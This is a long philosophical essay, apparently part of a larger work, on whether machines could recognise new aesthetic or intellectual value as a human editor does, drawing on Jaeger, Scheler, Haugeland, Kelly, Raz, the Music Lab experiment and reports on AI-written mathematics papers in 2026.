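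*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) argues that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce how life will evolve, because we can't list the uses of an engine block or a screwdriver and so can't prove that the two collections of uses are identical. But they plainly aren't identical, since a tractor can be built on an engine block but not on a screwdriver. Mathematicians also work with sets they can't always compare. For example, no general method can determine whether two programs list the same numbers, yet each program lists a definite set. It may still be impossible to predict which new uses will evolve, but that would limit people as much as computers.

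Roli and colleagues also imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but nothing would mark this as more relevant than the block's having moved to the left. Because no step looks like progress until the last one, they conclude that the robot would need luck unless somebody had programmed the answer in. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search is a partial counterexample, because it solved a hard maze without rewarding robots for getting nearer the exit. However, the maze was small, and a person had decided what counted as new.

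Roli and colleagues' general answer to such cases is that whatever a program discovers was already implicit in its design, its data or the measure of success its designers gave it. If "implicit" is defined this broadly, no success by a machine could count against their view. When a language model suggests using the corner of the block, the idea was implicit in what people have written about breaking things, but by the same standard it was also implicit in the past experience of any person who thinks of it.

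*CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repurpose tools, but it relies on uses listed in advance, so it doesn't settle whether this capacity needs a living, feeling subject. The instructions for producing the list specify six uses for each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and exclude any too rare to be practical. A better test would give an agent some odd objects and let people try out whatever it proposed.

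### Goals of one's own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks a deeper difference between organisms and programs is where their goals come from. A living cell makes the proteins and membranes that keep it going, and these in turn let it make more proteins and membranes. Its main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A person chooses a program's goal, even one as general as completing phrases in a language. Using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, Jaeger says a program exists in a *small world*, where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a *large world*, where most problems aren't. Nothing is good or bad for the program, so nothing in its world is relevant to it. He was still defending a similar view in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

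Roli and colleagues add that an AI system only turns inputs into outputs, and that none of its actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". A LessWrong post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that this phrase seems to mean memory, which a language model has gigabytes of in the numbers it learned during training. This is a fair reply to the phrase, but it doesn't answer Jaeger's point about survival, since no language model learned those numbers by keeping itself alive.

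Still, the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. Evolution gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, and the editor got many of her goals from parents, teachers and employers. Jaeger has a better criterion, that an organism can perish and has to work to prevent it. But it isn't clear how this bears on literary taste. If the editor became immortal and invulnerable tomorrow, she would presumably still see what was good about the inventories. Jaeger could reply that she learned to care about things while she was mortal. That would make mortality part of the history of her taste, but he would still need to show that nothing could acquire the same taste in another way. Nor is having goals of one's own enough for taste, since a bacterium has them and has no taste in literature. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that more complicated organisms develop new goals on top of old ones, but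 this doesn't show that such goals could only develop in something that began by trying to stay alive.

It is unclear whether this shows that organisms aren't computable, or only that present programs aren't organisms. In 2022 Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded that "organisms are not Turing machines". Two years later, Jaeger and colleagues wrote that "it no longer makes sense to ask" whether organisms are computable, because nobody can completely formalise them. These positions don't fit together well, because proving that no program does what an organism does requires an exact description of what the organism does, as Gödel had for the formal systems he studied.

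Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate systems that produce themselves. Roli and colleagues accept that a program can model the diagram that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used to represent the organisation of a living thing, and that one can always extend a model to cover behaviour it had missed. They insist that no single model will ever cover everything, but this supports only the conclusion that present programs aren't organisms.

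If the whole argument worked, it would refute reduction, because recognising what matters would take something besides computation. Anything that only runs a program would lack the capacity, though other machines could still have it. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Even if the argument worked, a program could still reach the same verdicts as something that has the capacity. Roli and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation. They reply that their theory explains more, but do not claim that the imitation would behave differently.

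### Values that one has to feel

Jaeger thinks even a bacterium can pick out what matters without being aware of anything. The German philosopher Max Scheler, by contrast, argued in *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–1916) that we can grasp values only through feeling, and that the intellect by itself is as blind to them as the ear is to colours. By feeling he meant, for example, feeling the nobility of a deed or the charm of a face, rather than feelings such as a headache, which aren't about anything.

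Scheler noticed that we can often feel a thing's value before we know what gives it that value. Someone can find a poem beautiful, or a stranger unpleasant, for a long time without being able to identify the features responsible. This describes the editor well. He also thought that values exist whether or not anybody feels them, and that love can reveal values to a person who was blind to them.

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim made a related claim about art, which he named the *acquaintance principle* in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. A judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the work, and one person can hardly ever pass it on to another. If a friend tells you that a film lasts three hours, you can tell other people so. If she tells you that it is magnificent, it would be odd to announce "It's magnificent" before you have seen it. An argument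 against machines could combine the two philosophers' ideas:

1. A judge who hasn't experienced a work can only rely on testimony about its value, which means taking someone else's word for it.
2. Someone who only takes another person's word for a value hasn't recognised it herself.
3. Computers have no experiences.
4. So computers don't recognise value.

But there are alternatives to experience other than testimony. A colour-blind cook could use a light meter to find out which peppers are red, without seeing red or asking anyone. Similarly, a program that reads an unpublished manuscript has no one's opinion of it to rely on. The program has learned from people's verdicts on other books, and its verdict on this one is more like an inference than testimony.

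Wollheim's principle, like Kant's account of taste, also excludes inference. The argument therefore depends on whether the principle is true, which philosophers have challenged in several ways. None of the painter Apelles's works survive, but it seems reasonable to believe that his paintings were good because ancient writers praised them. Some conceptual art also seems easy to judge from a description, since seeing Marcel Duchamp's urinal adds little to hearing that he submitted one to an exhibition.

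Others agree that relying on testimony about art is wrong, but disagree about why. In *Aesthetic Testimony* (2004), Aaron Meskin suggests that such testimony is often unreliable. People praise what they think they ought to like, as a restaurant critic may when she knows whose kitchen the food came from. If that is the problem, there would be nothing wrong with relying on a source with a good record. In *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Robert Hopkins distinguishes the view that testimony can't give us aesthetic knowledge from the view that it can, but a norm forbids us to use it. If the problem is only a norm, a system without experience could know that a book is good, though it shouldn't assert it.

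Yang gives a different reason why experience might matter. Text preserves only a small part of bodily experience, without much of the sensory and situational detail that people use to judge quality, and language models work with text alone. Yang thinks this limits current systems, but not necessarily every possible one. However, the manuscript is itself a text, so the editor gets nothing from its pages that a program couldn't also get. The editor adds memories, perhaps of clearing out her mother's house, though many people have written about doing that. A reduced record can also preserve enough for a particular judgement, just as we can recognise a caller even though the telephone removes much of the sound of their voice.

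*Functionalists* dispute the premise that computers have no experiences, at least if it covers every computer that could be built. They hold that a mental state is pleasure or pain because of what causes it and what it causes. The editor's pleasure came from reading the manuscript, held her attention, made her want to read it again and led her to defend it against her colleagues. If a state in a machine had all the same causes and effects, functionalists would say that the machine felt pleasure in the book.

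In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argues that computers can in principle do whatever brains do, because brains obey the laws of physics. The argument assumes that a computer can simulate everything those laws allow, which hasn't been settled. Brainard concludes more cautiously that if minds depend on physical matter, it isn't obviously impossible for that matter to be artificial. Searle could accept this and still deny that running a program is enough for a mind.

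Critics of functionalism say they can imagine a machine with all the right causes and effects that feels nothing. Functionalists reply that imagining something doesn't make it possible. The story of Mary, the colour scientist, is another reason to think that feeling involves more than its causes and effects, but functionalists have answers to that too, and nobody has settled the dispute.

A machine may be able to match an editor's verdicts without feeling anything. If the editor's feeling made no difference to her verdict, the machine can do without it. If it did, something else in the machine might make the same difference, whether or not the machine felt anything. Anyone who claims that feeling is necessary would have to show that nothing else could do this. The gambling task doesn't show that, because it is weak evidence that bodily feelings guide good choices even in people.

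If the argument from feeling is sound, nothing without experience can have the capacity. But the argument refutes reduction only if we also assume that computation alone can't produce experience. A functionalist could agree with Scheler that people feel values and still think that running the right program is enough to feel them.

### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". To understand a story, readers often have to see why a character is ashamed or what she stands to lose. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares who it is can care about such things, and that only such a being can understand what it reads. A machine might record that a cradle has new initials, but in his view it couldn't understand what they mean to the family who owned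 it.

If Haugeland was right, machines can answer many questions about stories without understanding them. Brainard mentions a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 could discern the emotions and intentions of characters in a short story. Haugeland's defenders would say that the answers don't matter to the model, which may be true but doesn't make the answers wrong.

Brainard's own argument is about creativity, and she limits it to the language models available in 2023:

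1. Nobody can be creative in making something if she already knows exactly what she will make and how. (Brainard takes this from the philosopher Berys Gaut.)
2. So being creative involves finding something out.
3. Being creative also involves acting as an agent, and it would be surprising if this had nothing to do with what the person finds out.
4. So creative people act partly from *curiosity*, a motive to seek knowledge, understanding or something similar.
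5. Models such as ChatGPT have no such motive.
6. So they aren't creative, even when they produce new and valuable things.

She illustrates this with two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse, though only one is creative. The uncreative carpenter follows a library book step by step and only wants a passable result. The creative one starts with a vague idea and partly wants to see what she can make.

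Brainard supports the claim that ChatGPT has no curiosity by citing ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. This is poor evidence, because developers influence how their models describe themselves. She also points out that ChatGPT pursues nothing until someone prompts it. She allows that it may in some sense have inherited preferences from people, but thinks they "do not matter to the model".

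She also borrows a test from the philosopher Lani Watson. Someone who turns down free information about a subject usually isn't curious about it. A program that received Schmidhuber's reward for learning to compress data could pass, because it would seek out whatever it expected to learn from. This is consistent with Brainard's conclusion about the models of 2023, but it suggests that a program can have something that works like a motive to learn. She would then have to rely on the claim that learning doesn't matter to the program, which is Haugeland's complaint.

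But the editor didn't write the manuscript, and she might not need what its author needed. People can recognise value without being curious about it at the time. A competition judge who has read 300 entries and wants only to go home can still see that the next one is superb. An art dealer who cares only about money may be an excellent judge of art. Huck Finn, if he did respond to Jim as a person, wasn't trying to find anything out.

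Curiosity probably helped them earlier. The dealer must have looked hard at a great many paintings, and a reader who wants to know whether she is right will go back and check. The editor's interest also helped her decide which manuscripts to read twice. But a publisher can get some of these effects from a program that has no motive by having it read all 1,000 rejected manuscripts twice. This works when there is a pile to go through, but less well when nobody knows where to look, because a person then has to choose a direction or give the program a way to choose one.

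Motive seems to matter more for credit. Brainard uses the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that an action belongs to a person in a special sense if it shows what she stands for. ChatGPT wrote Brainard a sonnet in praise of cheese, but nobody would conclude from it that ChatGPT loves cheese. Stokes and Paul make a compatible point in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. When people learn that a program made pictures they admired, they still find the pictures lovely or balanced, but they hesitate to call the program creative. Similarly, a program could judge a manuscript correctly even if it deserved no praise for doing so.

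Another of Brainard's examples, from the philosopher Susan Wolf, concerns recognition as well as credit. Suppose we learned that astigmatism had made El Greco insensitive to the elongated style of his portraits. Wolf thinks it would then be a mistake to judge him by what we see in them. It also seems that he wouldn't have recognised what is good about that style, but because he lacked a perception, not a motive. A program that measured every figure wouldn't have his problem unless it also had to see the figures as we do, which brings back the argument from feeling.

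Whether recognition requires caring depends partly on what a judgement of value is. A realist can say that a dealer who cares only about money still detects a painting's merit, as a thermometer detects heat. But if expressivists are right, a dealer who approves of nothing but money isn't judging the painting good. He has only worked out what other people will approve of. The expressivist therefore has a reason to agree with Haugeland that recognition requires caring, though she requires the dealer to care about paintings rather than about acquiring knowledge.

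If caring is necessary only for credit, Haugeland's complaint refutes none of the three claims. If it is necessary for recognition, machines that care about nothing lack the capacity. To also refute reduction, one would have to show that no computation could amount to caring, not just that the computers of 1979 or the chatbots of 2023 didn't care. The complaint doesn't refute matching in either case. A publisher could use a program's verdicts without deciding whether the program deserves credit, though other readers might not treat those verdicts as reasons to value a book.

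## Whether a new value needs a community to accept it

Readers might refuse to treat a program's verdict as a reason to value a book, even if the program were usually right. The Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly thinks people would be right to respond similarly to a machine that makes art. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), he argues that the most radical kind of creativity depends on how a community responds to a new work, and that a community can't properly respond to a machine's work in the way required.

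### Schoenberg's vision

Kelly's main example is Arnold Schoenberg. In March 1913 Schoenberg conducted a concert in Vienna that ended in a riot during an orchestral song by Alban Berg. People broke furniture, and police arrested the organiser for punching a composer of operettas. About ten years later, Schoenberg worked out his method of using all twelve notes of the scale so that none dominates. Composers now use his techniques in film scores and Broadway musicals, and Kelly credits him with changing what people understand music to be. A toddler at a piano may also hit a new sequence of notes, so novelty isn't enough. Some community has to accept the new thing as good, though this may take generations. The argument then runs:

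1. Radical creativity changes what a community counts as good.
2. A work can do this only if people can take it as a vision of how the world should be. (Kelly thinks Schoenberg's listeners heard the spare, anti-traditional modernity of early twentieth-century Vienna.)
3. It would be a mistake to take an algorithm's output that way.
4. So no machine can change our standards.

Kelly accepts that people could easily build a machine whose music differs from today's good music as much as Schoenberg's differed from the music of his time. The machine would only need to modify its own rules of composition. But he denies that such music could change our idea of what good music is.

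This argument is about composers, and the editor didn't compose anything. Suppose a program picks the inventory novel out of the rejected pile and the house prints it. A person wrote the book, so readers can take it as her vision of life, however the publisher came across it. The second and third steps are about whoever makes a work, so they don't count against a program that finds one. But editors also vouch for books and persuade other people to read them. If a new value needs acceptance, this part of an editor's work matters, and readers may not care what a program recommends.

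### Standards that changed without an author's vision

The second step seems too strong even for art. Someone watching a musical that borrows from Schoenberg may find the scene tense without knowing anything about Viennese modernity. In Danto's example, the curators who moved masks into art museums didn't have to share or even know the carvers' vision.

People can come to value something that nobody made. The literary historian Marjorie Hope Nicolson described in 1959 how English writers of the seventeenth century often thought of mountains as ugly deformities, while writers a century or so later found them sublime. Poets and painters helped to teach people this, but people didn't have to regard a mountain as anyone's vision of the good. A machine's output might change taste in the same way, with people supplying that vision.

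Kelly partly allows this. He says that an artist needn't respond consciously to what society needs, as long as we can interpret the work as such a response. His argument then depends mainly on its third step, which he supports with the familiar example of a monkey that types *Othello* by accident. We wouldn't call the monkey a great playwright, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to anything produced by an arbitrary act or an algorithm.

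But a monkey that had typed *Othello* would almost certainly type gibberish next, whereas a program that wrote ten fine plays in ten attempts wouldn't be doing it by accident. Kelly could reply that the program still has no vision to express. If human thought is computation, though, Schoenberg's music came from an algorithm too. Kelly rejects that view of the mind, and says that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would qualify as human but a program wouldn't. So his third step depends on the unsettled question of whether computation could ever amount to feeling or caring.

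What people believe about a work's origin also matters. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, gives examples from photography competitions. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an image he had made with AI, then revealed this and refused the prize. In 2024 Miles Astray placed third in a category for AI images with a real photograph of a flamingo, and the organisers withdrew his award when they found out. Another organiser disqualified Suzi Dougherty's real photograph because it looked too perfect to be real. In each case the picture stayed the same while somebody's belief about who or what had made it changed.

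Suppose a program had written the inventory novel, the house had published it under an invented name, and readers found out six years later, after four other houses had published books full of inventories. The house would have a new criterion on its scoring sheet because of something a machine wrote, so the conclusion that no machine can change our standards would be false. This would hold even if readers felt cheated, and even if Kelly were right to say that only the human imitators had a vision and that the program gave them an accident to build on.

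### A barrier that people could remove

Kelly says his claim isn't absolute, because it depends on the norms people allow to govern their culture. People have attributed genius to lifeless totems before, and might one day attribute creativity to machines. He thinks this would happen because people had belittled themselves, not because machines had surpassed them.

The barrier is then *standing*, which means having your judgement counted when a community settles what is good. People can recognise value without having standing. Carmita Wood apparently knew that the professor was wronging her, but the official who decided her claim gave her judgement no weight. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, partly so that reviewers wouldn't judge them as a woman's work. Conversely, a celebrity on a prize jury may have standing but no taste. So even if readers ignore a program's recommendations,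 the program may still be able to tell good books from bad ones.

Kelly would presumably answer that the official was wrong to ignore Wood, but that readers would be right to ignore a machine. He would then need a fact about machines that justifies ignoring them, such as that they feel nothing or don't care about books. That would be an argument about machines' capacities, and it would have to succeed without the point about communities. If there is no such fact, refusing to listen to machines is only a custom, which people could change.

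Kelly also says that a machine that could persuade physicists of the worth of its ideas as well as Einstein did would have to be treated like a human being, with dignity and moral worth. This seems unnecessary for a machine that only judges ideas. Chess players defer to programs about which position is better, and they don't think this gives the programs rights. They can check the advice by playing on, but a publisher would have to check a program's advice about strange novels by keeping a record of all its choices, as with an editor's.

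### Proofs that nobody understands

Kelly argues that mathematics is no exception to his view, even though a theorem is true whether or not anyone likes it. Suppose a machine produces a proof of an important open problem. If experts can follow the proof, the machine may deserve applause, but it hasn't gone massively beyond them. If even the best mathematicians can't follow it, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone. Either way, Kelly concludes, no machine massively surpasses people in mathematical creativity.

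The first half of this dilemma rests on a confusion between following an idea and finding it. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quicker than finding the factors, and a student can follow in an afternoon a proof she would never have found herself. Kelly himself thinks that Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck reshaped mathematics. They could still have been far ahead of the other mathematicians who came to understand their work.

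The second half is more convincing. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The computer checked thousands of types of map, far too many to check by hand, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians who accepted the result were only trusting a machine that might make mistakes. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verifies every step. This removes most of the worry about mistakes, but reading the program's report still doesn't teach anyone *why* four colours are enough. Mathematicians can therefore have excellent evidence that a theorem is true without the understanding that Kelly thinks a proof should give.

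### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought significant into 372 families. Mathematicians have had to ask whether the results are correct and whether they matter, and have often answered the two questions differently.

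The record on correctness is good so far but incomplete. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised another 14. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones without a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

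An earlier result falls between the two halves of Kelly's dilemma. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow, along with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, just not the one the paper describes. So mathematicians have good reason to think that a computer has checked a solution, but the accompanying paper doesn't explain that solution.

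Opinions about importance vary much more. One manuscript greatly extends the region where mathematicians know that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, is never zero. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote on X that it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory and found only seven notable. To the physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), a few of the results seem important, but most of the papers are so long and hard to read that they seem "pretty useless", even if they are correct. Another mathematician, after trying to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, told a colleague that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into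 the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

Some go further and deny that solving problems this way is worth much. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems only because solutions stand in for new understanding, which is what matters. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejects OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics (The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes its statement). Its members had taken a side before they saw the manuscripts, so their verdict is weak evidence about the manuscripts. Strassler's complaint is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because he uses the word "transformative" about recent AI models.

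Kelly is right that many mathematicians want to understand a proof, not just know that a program has checked it. But Kelly divides proofs into those people can understand and those they can't, which leaves out proofs that people could come to understand with some work. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, spent ten days with a colleague working through and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. Kogler thinks their version is much better than the one OpenAI released. The editor's critics similarly needed time to explain the inventories.

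The manuscripts are weaker evidence about novel value than the excitement suggests. People posed famous problems, such as those about the zeta function, and decided long ago that the answers would matter. When OpenAI announced an earlier set of results in August, the computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote that he felt the importance of the problems "in my bones" (Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). A machine that solves such problems does well by an existing standard, as AlphaZero did at chess.

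Some of the questions in the October release may be an exception. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, somebody could mix the model's questions with some from doctoral students, hide the source of each question, and find out how often experts thought each kind worth answering.

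The flood of proofs may change mathematicians' standards anyway. An anonymous early-career mathematician, also writing in Planet Musings, reports solving enough open problems with GPT Pro in a month to fill ten papers this semester, and thinks publishing them all would clearly be wrong. The same writer suggests abolishing journals and giving people credit for explaining results to one another in person. A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard has recommended changes to how departments review and hire. If departments adopt them, machines will have helped change what counts as good work in mathematics by making an admired achievement easy, without anybody taking the manuscripts as a vision of how the world should be.

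People would still choose the new standard. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this to remain their job and says the community will need to decide which results matter (The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). The early-career mathematician agrees that the community, not OpenAI, decides what counts as scholarship. Both points are about who has the authority to decide. A program might predict the community's decisions well, or even make better ones, without having that authority.

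### Values that depend on a practice

Kelly ties a work's creativity to whether people eventually accept it. The philosopher Joseph Raz connected value to communities more loosely in *The Practice of Value* (2003). He held that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. Nobody could have played a brilliant game of chess, for example, before people played chess. He made exceptions, including the pleasures of the senses, the beauty of a sunset and the value of people. If he is right about the value of people, the professor's conduct towards Wood could be wrong even without a practice of calling it wrong.

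On Raz's account, agreement among the participants in a practice doesn't determine what is valuable. Chess players can all be wrong about whether a particular game was brilliant, and a value can outlast the practice that gave rise to it.

This makes it hard to say what the editor recognised. When the manuscript arrived, there was no practice of writing and reading inventory novels. If the merit of an inventory novel depends on that practice, the manuscript did not yet have that merit for her to recognise. Perhaps she responded to a value that the existing practice of reading novels sustained, such as the way early details can gain meaning later. She would then have been early only in noticing that a book without a plot could have that value.

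Or she may have seen that a worthwhile practice could develop around the book. Someone who has played hundreds of card games can read the rules of a new one and see that it would be good, before anyone has played it. Such a player does more than predict that the game will be popular, because she judges it by qualities she learned to value in existing games, such as a balance between luck and skill.

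Some descriptions of the editor become true only later. Danto pointed out that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, although nobody could have said so in 1618. "She accepted the first great inventory novel" may be the same kind of sentence. Once readers have a practice of valuing inventories, they can apply its standards to the manuscript and find that it was good, but their finding gives no reason to think that she detected anything at the time.

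Her own rereading might also have been the start of the practice. In that case she was helping to found a value, and standing matters because a practice needs other people to join in. A program could do what the card player does without anybody's permission, but it could help to found a practice only if people, or perhaps other programs, took up what it started.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

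Acceptance is at best an unreliable sign of value. In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured how unreliable it is with an experiment known as Music Lab. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

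The rankings differed substantially between worlds, so the songs' quality alone did not determine them. "Lockdown", by the band 52 Metro, came 26th of 48 among participants who chose without seeing any counts, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five by independent choice had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When the site listed songs in order of downloads, instead of scattering them over a grid, success became more unequal and even harder to predict.

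Salganik and Watts later showed participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. Many songs then kept some of their undeserved success or failure, though some of the best gradually recovered.

It would be odd to say that "Lockdown" was the best song in one world and one of the worst in another, when the only difference was what a few early listeners happened to download. Anyone who thinks that acceptance by a community *makes* a thing good has to say something like this. Raz doesn't, because he holds that practices sustain standards, and people who share a standard can still rank songs wrongly. Kelly's condition that *some* community must eventually accept a work is also easier to meet than it sounds. If a song has a 10% chance of catching on in each of eight separate worlds, the chance that it catches on in at least one of them is

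$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%.$$

Like the listeners who could see the download counts, the four houses that followed the editor had seen how her book was doing. Researchers can also see which papers are already famous when they decide what to cite, which is one reason to distrust citations as judgments of a paper's value. Literary history runs only once, so we can't find out whether the inventory novel would have caught on in seven other worlds. But a publisher could get a rough idea for a new manuscript by giving it to several groups of readers who can't see one another's reactions.

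Like the circus study, Music Lab doesn't measure how well anyone recognises *new* value, because the listeners whose choices set the standard already had their tastes when the experiment began.

### Departing from human taste on purpose

The British philosopher Alice Helliwell thinks it might be an advantage that a machine doesn't share human taste. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, she discusses her 2024 article about the *alignment problem*, the worry that people will build AI systems that don't share human values. Most writers on this problem focus on moral values, because a powerful system that didn't care about human life could kill people. Helliwell extends the problem to art and beauty. She defends a moderate position, taken from the philosopher Martin Peterson, that AI should share some human values but needn't match all of them all the time. She suggests that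 in art, people may sometimes want a system that doesn't share their taste, because it might create aesthetic value by challenging that taste.

This seems right about what people should hope for. A program that always agreed with the editor's colleagues would have rejected the manuscript too, and ten programs with the same taste are hardly better than one.

However, a page of random letters also departs from human taste, so Helliwell needs to explain why some departures are valuable and others worthless. If a departure is valuable because people come to enjoy it, then its value still depends on human acceptance, and Kelly can say that the vision is theirs. If nobody ever comes to enjoy it, the work would have to be good by a standard that no human holds. A realist can accept that such works might exist, but people would have no way to tell them from worthless ones.

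Raz's view also suggests that machines might have their own practices that sustain their own values. Agreement among machines wouldn't be enough to establish such values. When language models rated one another's pictures in the rebuilt Picbreeder, one run ended with soda-can lids that all had perfect scores, but few people would conclude from those scores that the lids were beautiful. Human communities can also agree that something worthless is valuable.

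Helliwell points out that what a creative system does in art may later have moral effects. There she wants it to stay close to human values, so she doesn't recommend that it depart from them everywhere.

A publisher could try her suggestion on a small scale, using a program to judge books rather than write them. Each year the publisher could print three books that the program recommends and every editor on the staff rejects, and three chosen at random from the same rejected manuscripts, without telling reviewers how any of them were chosen. After 20 years it would have published 60 of each. If reviewers came to admire 12 of the program's choices and only two of the random ones, the program would probably have detected something that the editors missed, even if no reader would have bought a book on its recommendation.
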